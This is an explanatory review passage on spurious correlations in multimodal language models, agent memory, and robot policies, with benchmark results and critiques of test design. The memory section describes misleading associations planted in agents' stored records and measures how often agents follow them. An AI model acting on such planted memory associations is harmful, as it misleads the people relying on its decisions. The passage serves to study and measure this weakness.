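Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in free text, need somewhat different tests. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites MM-SpuBench, a benchmark made for these models. Another approach, SpurLens, compares a model's accuracy on images with and without a suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this measures a correlation, not the effect of the cue. Images that happen to contain the cue may differ in other ways, as with hair colour in CelebA.

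Adding the cue to an otherwise unchanged input avoids that problem. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (September 2026) tested how six models, including GPT-5.1, respond when a false sentence accompanies an image. Text beside an image is usually accurate, so relying on it is generally reasonable, but it fails in this test. Some of the images are AI-generated scenes that defy expectations and are hard to interpret even without the false text. The ordinary images come from ImageNet and aren't fully matched to the generated ones, so a difference in results between the two kinds could have several causes.

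Scoring free-text answers also adds error. Human labels agreed with the automatic scores on 99.5% of 200 GPT-5.1 answers, but on only 90.2% of 1,799 answers in a check that concealed the test condition. Several of the models are available only through their developers' services, where they can change without notice, so their scores apply only to the date of the test.

### False lessons in an agent's memory

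Some AI agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve them when they seem relevant. A record can contain a misleading association, and the agent may act on it long after the original task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this in May 2026, with 21,972 associations drawn from household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. It covers three causes of spurious correlation:

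- **A recorded common cause.** In the household tasks, agents that visit the fridge first tend to succeed. This is because both are common in tasks that involve cooling something.
- **An unrecorded common cause.** Well-trained agents both explore in a spiral and succeed more often, but the memory doesn't record how well trained an agent was.
- **Selection.** An efficient method and a lucky starting location both shorten a task. If the memory system prefers short records, the two can become associated in the retrieved records even if they are unrelated overall.

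The benchmark checks each association in two ways. The first is to condition on the suspected cause. For example, visiting the fridge first has a correlation of 0.62 with success overall, but 0.03 among tasks of the same type. The second is to intervene, for example by removing the preference for short records, and see whether the association disappears. The benchmark includes an association only if both checks indicate that it is spurious.

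Some published examples of these checks don't make sense. In one, the spiral pattern is held fixed and its correlation with success supposedly persists, but something that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. In another, a correlation caused by selecting short records supposedly vanishes when length is held fixed, but holding length fixed is also a form of selection, so it should tend to create the correlation.

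The table gives results for the household tasks with one language model, Qwen3.6-27B. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning followed the spurious association.

| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
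| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory improved accuracy on the original tasks but made agents much more likely to follow the planted associations. The second result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the associations appear only in the memory records, which agents without memory never see. A fairer baseline would be an agent with the same memory system but records that don't contain the associations.

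The wording of the questions is also a problem. One asks whether a task will succeed given that the agent visited the fridge first, and "yes" is scored as the spurious answer. But visiting the fridge first does predict success in those records, so "yes" may be a sensible forecast if the agent doesn't know the type of task. It would be a mistake to conclude that visiting the fridge first causes success, and asking whether an agent should do so would test for that mistake more directly.

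### Robots that follow the camera view

Researchers can sometimes see why a robot model failed, because the robot carries out a different task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three policies (models that turn camera images and instructions into movements) to put a spoon on a towel, but all three picked up a Coke can. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets from many laboratories, and the two tasks came from different datasets. The policies had apparently learned to choose a task by how the scene looked.

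Combining separate datasets can create such a shortcut even if no single dataset contains one. Suppose two datasets of equal size share no tasks and no camera views, and within each the task and the view are independent. The normalized mutual information between task and view in the combined data is

$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and views within each dataset. With one task and one view per dataset, $C = 0$ and the value is 1. With five equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, it falls to 0.32. But the view still reveals with certainty which five tasks are possible, so a low value doesn't mean that the shortcut has gone.

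In Xing and colleagues' simulations, more variety within each dataset generally reduced reliance on the view. But variety helps only if it isn't tied to the task. When they gave each of ten tasks its own view, one policy's success rate on new combinations of task and view fell to zero.

They also introduced a direct measure called the shortcut degree. It is how often the policy performs the task that the camera view suggests instead of the one in the instruction, as judged by people watching the robot. The policy $\pi_0$, fine-tuned on a real robot with one object per camera view, had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2 when the views were swapped. Adding examples of a third object seen from both views lowered the shortcut degree to 0 and raised the success rate to 0.75.

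Kim, Kim and colleagues used the same measure to test a mitigation method, DILL, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026). DILL trains a policy to predict a representation of the next few moments that leaves out viewpoint, lighting and background. For the simulated test, they trained the policy on five tasks viewed only from the left and five viewed only from the right.

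| Policy | Success, training views | Success, new middle view | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary training, more varied images | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| DILL without the prediction step | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

The middle view is a useful control because it is unfamiliar but isn't associated with the wrong task. The ordinary policy succeeded only 22% of the time from the middle view, so a low success rate under swapped views could have been due to unfamiliarity alone. But the policy carried out a task associated with the view in 73% of the swapped trials, as measured by the shortcut degree. DILL did so in 5% of the swapped trials, succeeded in 58%, and failed in some other way in the remaining 37%.

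DILL was tested on a real robot after training in which the target object's colour correlated with the camera view. It reduced the shortcut degree from 47.2% to zero and raised the success rate from 29.7% to 80.2%. A variant that didn't predict the future did about as well (83.3%), so the benefit came mainly from removing information about the view.

A low shortcut degree applies only to the shortcut that the test was built to measure. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters one aspect of simulated tasks at a time, DILL's success rate fell from 81.6% on the original tasks to 68.4% with changed camera views and 2.9% with changed instructions. The policy OpenVLA-OFT showed the opposite pattern, with a success rate of 10.4% with changed camera views and 70.5% with changed instructions.
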